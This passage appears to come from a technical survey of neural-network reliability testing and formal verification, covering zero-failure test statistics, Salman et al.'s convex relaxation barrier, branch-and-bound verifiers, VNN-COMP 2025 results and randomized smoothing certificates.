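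Good systems often fail such a test. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 inputs without a failure. A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about $4.7/n$, or 1.6 in 1,000. If engineers then retrain the network, they have to start the count again unless they can show that the old results still apply to the new network.

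The alternative is to allow some failures and estimate the failure rate. Estimating a rate of 1 in 2,000 to within 1 in 2,000, with 95% confidence, takes about 7,700 randomly chosen cases, according to a formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026).

All these calculations require the probability of generating a test case to equal the probability of meeting that case in operation, a condition stated in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). If all 3,000 frames show near, visible pedestrians, the limit of 1 in 1,000 applies only to such frames, and the test sets no limit on the failure rate for distant, hidden pedestrians.

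The inputs also have to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 frames come from ten drives, and the conditions of a drive make the detector fail on all its frames or on none. The tester then has ten independent results rather than 3,000, and the upper limit is 26% of drives. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers that developers may have adjusted a system specifically to pass the test. Sicking and colleagues suggest hiding some test cases from developers.

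Even a properly drawn test can miss rare types of frame. If the network always fails on a type that makes up 1 in 10,000 of the frames in use, a random sample of 3,000 frames has a 74% chance of including none of that type.

### New types of failure and the decision to stop

Developers can often fix a type of failure once they have seen it, so they may care more about the types they haven't seen. The *Good–Turing* estimate of the chance that the next test reveals a new type is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. If 12 types of failure each appeared exactly once in 1,000 tests, the estimate is 1.2%. Kalai and colleagues used the same idea for facts that appear once in a training set.

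Li, Hays and colleagues turn this into a rule for when to stop testing in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026). An ordinary 95% limit is valid when the number of tests is fixed in advance. If developers recalculate it after every test and stop as soon as it is low enough, the chance that the limit is wrong can exceed 5%. Li and colleagues compute an upper limit that holds at every step simultaneously, so developers can stop whenever they like. On records of real coding sessions with AI agents, this limit was tighter than a Good–Turing limit corrected for repeated checking.

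No useful limit exists before looking at the data, because the failures could be spread over so many rare types that nearly every test would reveal a new one. The basic method also needs test inputs drawn independently from the same distribution as the inputs in use, and it concerns failures in general rather than confidence.

### When a search finds nothing

Inputs in a search are chosen because they are unusual, so $3/n$ doesn't apply. If a search tries a million inputs and finds no failure, this shows only that the network passed on those inputs. It doesn't limit the failure rate in use. For example, a search that starts from nearby, visible pedestrians and changes only the brightness will never try a distant, hidden one, however long it runs.

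Searches can also overlook failures among the inputs they consider. *SimFusion* audits a small random sample of candidates from its searches. For an emergency-braking system, 20% of the sampled candidates were failures that the method had missed.

A tester can recover a statistical limit by choosing inputs at random with known probabilities and correcting for how those probabilities differ from the ones in use, much as weighted conformal prediction does. Li and colleagues extend their method in this way. Every kind of input that occurs in use must have some chance of being chosen. A search that follows gradients from a few starting points doesn't meet this requirement.

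## Salman et al. (2019) and proofs about a network's outputs

A formal proof covers every input in a region, usually a small one around a single image, whereas a search covers only the inputs it tries.

### The verification problem

Let $f_i(x)$ be the logit of class $i$, and suppose that the network assigns an image $x_0$ to class $i^*$. The region $S$ often contains every image whose pixel values each differ from those of $x_0$ by at most some number $\epsilon$. Salman and colleagues call the network robust on $S$ if

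$$\min_{x \in S,\; i \neq i^*} \bigl(f_{i^*}(x) - f_i(x)\bigr) > 0.$$

The difference in brackets is the *margin* over class $i$. If the smallest margin is positive, the chosen class has the largest logit throughout $S$, so the network's answer doesn't change within $S$. With ten classes, there are nine minimisation problems, one for each of the other classes.

Most verifiers compute a lower bound on the margin over $S$ instead of its exact minimum. A positive bound proves robustness, but a negative bound is inconclusive because the true minimum may still be positive. Adversarial attacks search $S$ for an input with a negative margin. A single such *counterexample* shows that the network is not robust on $S$, but failing to find one is also inconclusive.

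### Why an exact answer can take so long

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that, for ReLU networks, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Writing a logic puzzle as a network shows the difficulty. *3-SAT* is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables satisfies every clause in a formula, where each clause has three terms joined by "or", such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a hidden unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(c-a-b)$ outputs 1 when this clause is false and 0 when it is true. With one such unit for each clause, the sum of their outputs is 0 exactly when the whole formula is true.

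The network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which have no meaning in the puzzle. A second output, the sum of $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2a-1)$ over all the variables, excludes them, because each term is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when some input makes both outputs zero. A verifier that was always fast could then be used to solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

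The difficulty comes from the bend in each ReLU. Suppose the input $z$ to a neuron lies between $l$ and $u$ for all images in the region. The neuron is *stable* if $l \ge 0$, when it passes its input on unchanged, or if $u \le 0$, when it always outputs 0. If $l < 0 < u$, it is *unstable*, and the verifier has to consider both cases. Once every sign is fixed, the network is linear and the minimum is easy to find, but $n$ unstable neurons can have up to $2^n$ combinations of signs, which is more than $10^{90}$ for $n = 300$. Reluplex, an exact verifier from 2017, could take several hours to find the smallest change that fools a network with 300 neurons and only five inputs.

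### The triangle relaxation

A *convex relaxation* avoids these combinations by replacing each unstable ReLU with looser constraints. The output $h$ no longer has to equal $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. It only has to satisfy

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

On a graph of $h$ against $z$, these constraints enclose a triangle. Two sides are the arms of the ReLU, and the third is the straight line that joins their ends. This triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains the whole ReLU. Since the constraints are all linear, finding the smallest margin becomes a *linear program*, which computers solve efficiently.

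The relaxed constraints allow everything the real network can do and some things it cannot, so the smallest margin they allow is a lower bound on the true minimum. Stable neurons add no looseness, and for the others the looseness is greatest at $z=0$, where the real neuron outputs 0 but the triangle allows any value up to $-ul/(u-l)$.

For example, take two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons

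$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),$$

and a margin of $2.5 - h_1 - h_2$. If both neurons are on, their sum is $(x_1+x_2)+(x_1-x_2) = 2x_1$, which is at most 2. If only one is on, the sum is $x_1+x_2$ or $x_1-x_2$, again at most 2. The margin is therefore always at least 0.5, and the network is robust on the whole square of inputs.

The relaxation cannot prove this. The input to each neuron ranges from −2 to 2, so the upper side of each triangle is $h \le z/2+1$. Adding the two gives

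$$h_1+h_2 \;\le\; \frac{(x_1+x_2)+(x_1-x_2)}{2}+2 \;=\; x_1+2 \;\le\; 3.$$

The linear program reaches this value at $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$, where it allows both neurons to output 1.5 although they actually output 1. Its bound on the margin is $2.5-3=-0.5$, which is too loose to prove the property even though the property is true.

An even simpler method, *interval bound propagation*, computes only the range of each neuron. Each neuron's output here lies between 0 and 2, so the sum could be as large as 4 and the bound on the margin is −1.5. The triangles give a tighter bound because they preserve how each neuron depends on the shared input $x_1$.

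### One limit for a whole family of verifiers

By 2019 many verifiers used some form of this idea, but their inventors had described them in very different terms. Salman and colleagues put these verifiers into a common framework. Methods in this framework replace the nonlinear function in each layer with a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound. The framework also covers sigmoid units, max pooling and other nonlinearities.

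The fastest methods in this family bound each ReLU with one straight line above and one below. In Fast-Lin, DeepZ and Neurify the two lines are parallel. CROWN and DeepPoly can choose a different slope for each neuron's lower line, which gives tighter bounds. All of these methods can work backwards from the margin, replacing each neuron with whichever of its lines gives a safe bound, rewriting the result in terms of the previous layer, and repeating until only the inputs remain. This takes no linear programming, so it is practical for fairly large networks. In the example it gives 3, the same as the full triangle, because only the upper lines matter there.

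Other verifiers solve the *dual* problem. They give each constraint a weight and add up the weighted constraints, as the derivation of the bound 3 did with equal weights, instead of looking for the worst values that the constraints allow. Any permitted weights give a valid bound, and the verifier looks for the weights that give the tightest one. Salman and colleagues prove that, for a relaxation in their framework, the best weights give the same bound as the worst values, under a mild condition on how steep the bounding functions are. Solving the dual of a relaxed problem can therefore be faster or more convenient, but it doesn't give a tighter bound.

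A 2018 method by Dvijotham and colleagues applies duality to the original problem without relaxing the ReLUs. The second main theorem shows that its best bound still only equals that of the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation, provided that no two outputs of a nonlinear layer share an input. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh layers meet this condition, and so does max pooling over windows that don't overlap.

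The example shows why exact ReLUs don't help. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = z/2+|z|/2$, the true sum is

$$h_1+h_2 = x_1 + \frac{|x_1+x_2|}{2} + \frac{|x_1-x_2|}{2}.$$

At its best weights, the dual method in effect maximises these three terms separately. Each can reach 1, so the bound is 3. But the last two never add up to more than 1 for inputs in the square. The bound doesn't reflect this limit because the method treats the neurons one by one, even though it describes each neuron exactly.

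This shared limit is the "convex relaxation barrier" of the paper's title. "Tightest" here means tightest for one nonlinear layer at a time. A convex relaxation of the entire network could give the exact answer, but computing that relaxation would in general be as hard as solving the original problem. The barrier also doesn't apply to exact verifiers or to randomized smoothing, the subject of another 2019 paper led by Salman.

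### Measuring the gap

The theorems show that a limit exists but not how far it is from the true value. Salman and colleagues therefore computed the tightest bound in the framework for a range of ReLU networks. They solved linear programs, layer by layer, to find the largest and smallest input to every hidden neuron, then solved one more for each rival class. They estimate that a network with 10,000 neurons needs about 100,000 programs for ten images, which would take 11 days at ten seconds per program. The study solved about 100 million programs on a cluster of 1,000 machines and took more than 22 CPU-years.

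Salman et al. compared the result with those of three other methods: a fast relaxation by Wong and Kolter from the same framework; projected gradient descent (PGD), a strong attack; and an exact solver based on mixed-integer programming. The solver had up to an hour for each problem.

In the first experiment they bounded the *robust error*, the share of MNIST test images that the network misclassifies, either unchanged or after some change of at most $\epsilon$. The attack gives a lower bound on this share, since every success is an image the network gets wrong. The relaxations give upper bounds by proving that no such change makes the network misclassify certain images. All the results below are percentages for a network design with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. A range for the exact solver means it ran out of time on some images.

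| Training | $\epsilon$ | Ordinary error | Attack (at least) | Exact solver | Tightest relaxation (at most) | Fast relaxation (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 2.05 | 10.06 | 10.16 to 13.48 | 26.41 | 35.11 |
| Normal | 0.03 | 2.05 | 20.37 | 20.43 to 48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
| Normal | 0.05 | 2.05 | 53.37 | 53.37 to 94.04 | 97.95 | 99.39 |
| On attacked images | 0.03 | 1.53 | 4.17 | 4.18 to 5.78 | 10.04 | 13.40 |
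| On attacked images | 0.05 | 1.62 | 6.06 | 6.11 to 11.38 | 23.29 | 33.09 |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 3.33 | 15.86 | 16.25 to 34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| With the relaxation | 0.1 | 4.09 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |
| With the relaxation | 0.2 | 15.72 | 33.85 | 36.33 | 37.50 | 41.67 |
| With the relaxation | 0.3 | 39.22 | 57.29 | 59.85 | 60.17 | 66.85 |
| With the relaxation | 0.4 | 67.97 | 81.85 | 83.17 | 83.62 | 87.89 |

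For the network trained on attacked images with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the exact solver proved that at most 34.37% of test images are vulnerable or misclassified. The tightest relaxation could only prove a limit of 61.59%. So the network is provably robust on at least 27% of the test images where no method in the framework can show it. The tightest relaxation lowered the limit by about 10 points compared with the fast one, much less than the 27-point gap that remained.

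The networks in the last four rows were trained with Wong and Kolter's relaxation in the loss, which favors weights that make the relaxation tight. The gap nearly disappears, but the error on unaltered digits rises steeply with $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0.3$, this small network misclassifies 39% of them.

The second experiment was a search for the smallest $\epsilon$ at which a counterexample exists. The attack gives an upper bound and the relaxations give lower bounds. The table shows the results averaged over ten images from each dataset and multiplied by 1,000. The last column is the attack's result divided by that of the tightest relaxation, calculated from the paper's median gaps.

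| Network | Training | Fast relaxation | Tightest relaxation | Attack | Typical ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | Normal | 15.0 | 18.9 | 52.7 | 2.6 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | On attacked images | 73.4 | 85.9 | 155.2 | 1.8 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | With the relaxation | 153.2 | 160.8 | 226.7 | 1.4 |
| MNIST, nine layers of 500 | Normal | 12.6 | 16.8 | 45.8 | 2.7 |
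| MNIST, nine layers of 500 | On attacked images | 20.8 | 28.5 | 129.5 | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | Normal | 7.5 | 8.5 | 20.1 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | On attacked images | 24.3 | 27.6 | 37.9 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | With the relaxation | 67.3 | 77.8 | 157.0 | 1.8 |

For MNIST networks trained normally or on attacked images, the smallest change the attack found was about 1.5 to 5 times the proved bound. For MNIST networks trained with the relaxation, it was less than 1.5 times the bound. On CIFAR-10, typical ratios ranged from about 1.3 to 2.1. In the first row of the table, replacing the fast relaxation with the tightest one closed only a tenth of the gap between the bound and the smallest change the attack found.

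Part of the gap in the second experiment could come from the attack, since a better attack might find smaller changes. The first experiment suggests that this part is modest for small networks, because where the exact solver finished, the attack had already found most of the failures, for example 13.39% out of 14.45%. The evidence is also limited because ten images is a small sample and all the networks were small even by the standards of 2019. Salman and colleagues also found ratios of about two to three in networks with random weights, so training alone doesn't explain the looseness.

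Somebody who wants to verify an existing network can't avoid the gap by choosing a better method from the framework. The barrier may matter less for a new network, because training can adapt the weights to a loose method. Salman and colleagues mention that Gowal and colleagues got the best verified accuracy of 2018 by training with interval bound propagation, the method that gives 4 in the example.

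### Robustness proofs do not address calibration

Every bound in the paper concerns differences between logits, and the proofs use only the signs of those differences. Dividing all the logits by a temperature of 2 halves each difference but doesn't change its sign. A robustness proof therefore holds both before and after temperature scaling, although scaling can greatly change the expected calibration error. Because the same proof can hold for a badly calibrated network and a well calibrated one, it can't be evidence of calibration.

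A network that ignores its input and always gives "pedestrian" a logit 10 higher than any other is robust on every region, but it is confidently wrong on every frame without a pedestrian.

The robust error uses the true labels, so it combines accuracy with stability. But a vulnerable image adds the same amount to the error whether the network gave it a confidence of 0.51 or 0.99.

### Relaxations that pass the limit

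Salman and colleagues name the places where their framework loses information. It treats the inputs to a layer's neurons as if they could vary independently within a box, passes loose bounds from each layer to the next, and loses a little information at every unstable neuron. A method that improves on any of these can get past the barrier.

One way is to relax a neuron together with the weighted sum that feeds it, as Anderson and colleagues proposed in 2018. The triangle describes $h_1$ as a function of the single number $x_1+x_2$. A relaxation over both inputs can also use the limits on each one. Since $x_1$ is at most 1, $h_1$ is at most $1+x_2$. For the same reason, $h_2$ is at most $1-x_2$. Adding these gives

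$$h_1+h_2 \le (1+x_2)+(1-x_2) = 2,$$

which is exact and proves the margin of 0.5. Each constraint still involves only one neuron. The drawback is that a neuron with many inputs can have an enormous number of such constraints, so a verifier can use only some of them.

Another way is to constrain several neurons together. In the example, the absolute values in the formula for the true sum never add up to more than 2, so

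$$h_1+h_2 \le x_1+1.$$

This single constraint also gives the exact bound of 2. No combination of triangles implies it, because it expresses that the two neurons can't be far from their bends at the same time. The number of possible groups of neurons grows very quickly, so the practical problem is finding the few joint constraints that help.

*Semidefinite* relaxations, which Raghunathan and colleagues applied to this problem in 2018, account for interactions between neurons more generally. The method represents the ReLU as $h \ge 0$, $h \ge z$ and $h(h-z)=0$, then relaxes the quadratic equation for a whole group of neurons together. The result is sometimes tighter than the triangle relaxation and sometimes looser, for example when a layer has just one neuron. The method is also harder to extend beyond ReLU.

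### Branch and bound

The approach that now dominates keeps the loose relaxation and applies it to smaller problems. *Branch and bound* picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem in two, one part in which the neuron is on and one in which it is off. In each part that neuron is linear and needs no triangle. If the relaxation still can't prove a part, the verifier splits it again on another neuron. In the example this goes as follows:

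| Subproblem | Bound on $h_1+h_2$ | Bound on the margin | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 3 | −0.5 | split on $h_1$ |
| $h_1$ off | 2 | 0.5 | proved |
| $h_1$ on | 3 | −0.5 | split on $h_2$ |
| $h_1$ on, $h_2$ off | 2 | 0.5 | proved |
| $h_1$ on, $h_2$ on | 2 | 0.5 | proved |

Splitting on both signs recovers the true maximum of 2. The verifier didn't have to check all four sign combinations, because the triangle for $h_2$ was already tight enough with $h_1$ off. Stopping early in this way makes the method practical on large networks.

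If the verifier keeps splitting until no unstable neurons remain, every subproblem is linear and can be solved exactly, so with enough time the search always ends in a proof or a counterexample. The problem is still NP-complete, and in the worst case the number of subproblems doubles with each neuron split.

The idea is older than the 2019 paper, which lists a branch-and-bound verifier from 2018 among the hybrid methods outside its framework. Later verifiers improved largely by becoming faster. The verifier $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN uses the line-based bounds of CROWN, which a graphics processor can compute efficiently. It adjusts the slopes of the lower lines by gradient ascent and builds the on/off constraints of each subproblem into the bounds. It also adds *cutting planes*, extra inequalities that can link several neurons, some of which it derives from the branch-and-bound search.

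Tighter relaxations take longer to compute. The tightest one took 22 CPU-years and gave slightly better bounds than a fast one. A verifier can instead split the problem into many easier subproblems and compute the fast bound on each.

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to speed up the search. For five networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the search trees contained between 163 and 2,535 subproblems. Each split along a path through the tree nearly always improved the bound. In four of the networks, the bound never got worse on at least 97% of paths, but in the fifth this was true of only 72%. A verifier can therefore skip ahead by splitting on several neurons at once, then search backwards for the point where the proof first succeeds. On 500 problems, this cut the average time by 17% to 30%.

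The number of unstable neurons strongly affects how hard a proof is. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, explain that every unstable ReLU forces an approximation and that the errors compound from layer to layer. They found that a verifier can rarely save time by reusing parts of old proofs when different problems make different neurons unstable.

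### What verifiers could solve in 2025

An annual competition gives the best comparison of current tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports results for seven verifiers run on computers of equal cost. Each task consisted of a network, a region of inputs, a property to prove and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

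The main track had 2,699 tasks in 16 sets. The winner, $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, solved 2,575 of them, or 95%. NeuralSAT came second with 2,437 and PyRAT third with 2,092. The winner's 95% is inflated because 1,080 of the tasks concerned two tiny text classifiers with 128 hidden neurons each, and it solved all of those. It solved 92% of the rest.

The table shows selected sets from the main track and from an additional track for sets with fewer votes from the teams. "Solved" counts both proofs and counterexamples.

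| Networks | Parameters | Tasks | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Image classifiers with seven layers of 250 neurons | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 180 | 85% |
| ResNet for TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 3.6 million | 200 | 87.5% |
| ResNets for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 64.5% |
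| Small vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 62.5% |
| VGG-16 for ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

Tools have become much faster at verifying the aircraft networks, which have 300 neurons and five inputs. When researchers first verified these networks in 2017, checking one property took anywhere from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 tasks with a limit of about two minutes per task.

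Size alone predicts the results poorly. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the winner solved every VGG-16 task. Those tasks ranged from letting a single pixel change to letting all 150,528 input values change. The transformers contain softmax and products of variables, which are harder to bound than ReLUs. Their designers had simplified them to two or three layers, and they classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The transformer tasks let each pixel change by at most 1/255 of its range.

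Whether a proof succeeds also depends on how the network represents its function. One set of tasks came from ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. The winner solved 78% of that set, which also contained some of the original networks. A proof may therefore fail because of how the weights are arranged rather than because of how the network behaves.

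The competition even included 3-SAT problems. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester turned 100 random formulas, with up to 100 variables each, into ReLU networks with known answers, and three tools solved all of them. Because verification is NP-complete, no known method is fast on every network, but existing tools can solve many particular cases.

These percentages don't estimate how often a tool would succeed on an engineer's own network. Several sets leave out easy cases. The team behind $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN proposed the tasks for CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the transformers, and removed those that an older version of its method could prove at once. It also removed transformer tasks with counterexamples that a standard attack could find. Other choices make the tasks easier. For example, the CIFAR-100 networks were trained with CROWN's bounds, so their weights suit this kind of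 proof. Each CIFAR-100 task had a time limit of 100 seconds, and a longer limit would probably have raised the percentage.

Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools are converging on branch and bound with fast linear bounds computed on graphics processors. Most of those bounds fall within Salman's framework, so the 2019 limit still applies to each subproblem. The tools get past the limit by splitting the problem into many subproblems, and most unsolved tasks are ones where time runs out before the tool has split the problem far enough.

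## Proved bounds on the confidence score

Bounds on the margins between logits also give bounds on the confidence, because softmax depends only on those margins.

### From margins to confidence

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $\exp(z_i)$ gives

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(z_j-z_i)}.$$

Each term in the sum shrinks as the margin $z_i-z_j$ grows. Suppose a verifier proves that, for every frame in a region, the logit for "pedestrian" exceeds the logit for "cyclist" by at least 2 and the logit for "neither" by at least 3. The confidence in "pedestrian" is then at least

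$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2}+e^{-3}} = \frac{1}{1+0.135+0.050} \approx 0.84$$

throughout the region. In the same way, upper limits on the margins give an upper limit on the confidence.

The true minimum confidence may be higher, because the two margins may be smallest on different frames. If they always add up to at least 7, for example, the confidence never falls below 0.88. More classes require larger margins. To prove a confidence of 0.9 from equal margins, a verifier needs margins of about 2.9 with three classes and 9.1 with 1,000.

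Temperature scaling changes a bound on confidence but doesn't affect a robustness proof. A temperature of 2 halves the margins to 1 and 1.5 and lowers the bound from 0.84 to 0.63.

The bound shows that no change within the region can move the confidence past a certain point, which rules out Galil and El-Yaniv's attacks on confidence within that region. A car that consults its other sensors when confidence falls below 0.8 would not start doing so because of a small change to this frame. Like a robustness proof, the bound doesn't show that the answer is right, since the calculation never uses the true label.

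### Randomized smoothing

The verifiers in the previous section have to follow every layer of the network, which limits the networks they can handle. *Randomized smoothing* avoids this by changing the classifier. It adds random noise to the image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and averages the results. If $F(x)$ is the network's probability for one class, the smoothed confidence is

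$$G(x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[F(x+\delta)\bigr], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, prove how slowly this average must change. Let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and measure the size $r$ of a change to the image by the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. If $G(x)=p$, then after any change of size at most $r$ the smoothed confidence lies between

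$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma\bigr) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p)+r/\sigma\bigr).$$

For a smoothed confidence of 0.9 and noise with $\sigma=0.5$, the limits are:

| Size of change | Lowest confidence | Highest confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The formula comes from the worst case, a network that outputs 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. If $x$ is on the side with output 1, $t$ standard deviations from the boundary, a share $\Phi(t)$ of its noisy copies stays on that side. Moving $x$ straight towards the boundary by $r$ lowers $t$ by $r/\sigma$, which gives the lower limit exactly. The proof shows that no other function with values between 0 and 1 and the same average at $x$ can change faster. It uses no information about the layers, so the limit holds for a network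 of any design or size.

The bound applies only to the smoothed classifier's averaged output, so the original network's confidence can still change abruptly. Anyone relying on the bound also has to measure the calibration of the averaged output separately.

### What smoothing costs

Nobody can compute the average exactly for a deep network, so it has to come from samples. *Robust and Accurate* (2022) describes the usual procedure, which Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2019. It certifies the smoothed classifier's answer, using the share of noisy copies that the network assigns to a class. This share is itself a smoothed confidence, for a network whose outputs are rounded to 0 or 1. With the settings that Salman's group used, the steps are:

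1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies and pick the class with the most votes.
2. Run it on another 100,000 copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Use the Clopper–Pearson method to find a lower limit $\underline{p}$ on the true share of votes, with a 0.1% chance of error.
4. If $\underline{p}$ is above 0.5, certify the answer for all changes smaller than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$. Otherwise, abstain.

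Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit is only 0.99993 and the certified size is $3.8\sigma$. With 1,000 copies, the certified size is at most $2.5\sigma$. Certifying the average score instead of the votes takes a similar amount of computation. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, gives a lower limit 0.006 below the measured average with 100,000 copies and 0.06 below it with 1,000, at the same error rate.

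Salman and colleagues improved these certificates by changing how the network was trained. At each step, they searched for the change to a training image that most lowered the smoothed confidence in the right class, then trained on noisy copies of the changed image. The certificates come from the sampling procedure run afterwards, not from the training itself. The table shows the percentage of test images that the smoothed classifier labelled correctly and certified at each size of change. The last column shows results when ImageNet pretraining and extra unlabelled images were also used.

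| Dataset and size of change | Cohen's training | Salman's training | With extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 61 | 73 | 81 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 43 | 58 | 63 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 22 | 38 | 37 |
| CIFAR-10, 2.0 | 7 | 18 | 18 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 49 | 56 | – |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 19 | 28 | – |
| ImageNet, 3.5 | 9 | 17 | – |

A change of size 0.5 could alter one pixel value by half its range. If spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, it alters each by a third of one brightness level. Each entry in the column comes from the best network for that size, so no single network achieves them all. More noise allows larger certificates but lowers accuracy. The ImageNet classifier that certified 38.2% of images against changes of one brightness level in every pixel value had an ordinary accuracy of only 54.6%.

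Smoothing nevertheless compared well with training on convex relaxations. When every CIFAR-10 pixel value could change by up to two brightness levels, Salman's group certified 68.2% of images and achieved an ordinary accuracy of 86.2%. A single network trained by Wong and Kolter's method reached 53.9% certified accuracy and 68.3% ordinary accuracy.

Each certificate takes 100,100 runs of the network, so certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes about a billion runs. On ImageNet, Salman's group certified a sample of 500 images, which takes about 50 million runs. Training took two to six days on four graphics processors. A car could not run the network 100,000 times for every frame, and fewer runs would mean smaller certificates or more frequent abstentions.

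Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, so 10,000 certificates could include ten false ones on average. This chance comes only from the random noise, so the 0.1% limit, unlike the 90% in conformal prediction, requires no assumption about where the images came from.

### Using the spread of the scores

Most smoothing methods certify only the predicted class. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) certifies how far an image can change before the smoothed confidence falls below a chosen threshold. It uses two measures of confidence: the average score of a class and the margin between the average scores of two classes. The method uses the distribution of scores over the noisy copies of the image as well as their average.

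Suppose two images both have a smoothed confidence of 0.6, to see why the distribution helps. On the first, the network gives "pedestrian" a score of 1 for 60% of the noisy copies and 0 for the rest. On the second, it gives a score of 0.7 for half the copies and 0.5 for the other half. For a change to the image half as large as the noise's standard deviation, Salman's formula gives the same lower limit of 0.40 for both.

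A tighter limit holds for the second image. Gaussian noise can reach every point, so if all noisy copies score at least 0.5, the network's output is at least 0.5 practically everywhere, and changing the image can remove only the extra 0.2 that some copies score. Half the copies of the original image score this extra 0.2, and by Salman's formula at least 31% still do after the change. The smoothed confidence therefore stays above $0.5+0.2\times0.31=0.56$. With real samples the limit would be a little lower, because a finite sample can't show that every possible copy scores at least 0.5.

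On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Kumar's group obtained significantly larger certified changes with the distribution of scores than without it.

### Upper limits on unfamiliar images

On an out-of-distribution image, the useful guarantee is an upper limit. A network that recognises digits should have low confidence when it gets a letter, and a small change to the letter should not raise it. Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You’re Unsure*, verify this property for networks that contain randomness themselves, such as Bayesian networks and networks with Monte Carlo dropout. The condition is

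$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{softmax}(z)_i\bigr] \le p_{\max}$$

for every class $i$ and every permitted change to the image, where the average is over the network's own randomness.

A verifier that ignores the probabilities can fail to prove a true property of this kind. Suppose a dropout network's confidence is 0.95 when a certain unit is on and 0.55 when it is off, and the unit is on half the time. The average confidence is 0.75, which satisfies a limit of 0.8, but a verifier that considers only the worst case gets 0.95, which exceeds the limit.

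Berrada and colleagues extend the dual method, which assigns a weight to each constraint between layers. In a random network, each constraint links two probability distributions, so they replace the weight with a function of the layer's activations. They prove that any choice of functions gives a valid upper bound, and that the best choice makes the bound exact for averages like the one above. Finding the best functions is intractable in general, so most of their experiments use linear ones.

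The final step maximises a softmax score minus a linear function of the logits. The algorithm solves this exactly in time proportional to $3^d$, where $d$ is the number of classes. Ten classes require 59,049 cases, which a cluster of processors can handle in milliseconds, but 100 classes would require about $5\times10^{47}$.

The tested detectors call an image unfamiliar when the network's confidence is below a threshold. The measure is the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a random familiar image gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%. The guaranteed AUC uses the proved upper limit on the confidence of each unfamiliar image after any change of at most $\epsilon$ per pixel value. An attack gives an upper limit on the worst-case AUC under such changes. All results are percentages.

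| Network | Familiar / unfamiliar | $\epsilon$ | Guaranteed, simple bounds | Guaranteed, Berrada | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, two layers of 128 | Digits / letters | 0.01 | 55.4 | 65.0 | 86.9 |
| Bayesian, two layers of 128 | Digits / letters | 0.05 | 18.9 | 36.1 | 88.8 |
| LeNet with dropout | Digits / letters | 0.01 | 0.0 | 29.8 | 71.6 |
| LeNet with dropout | Digits / letters | 0.05 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 44.0 |
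| VGG-64 with dropout | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 29.5 | 67.4 |

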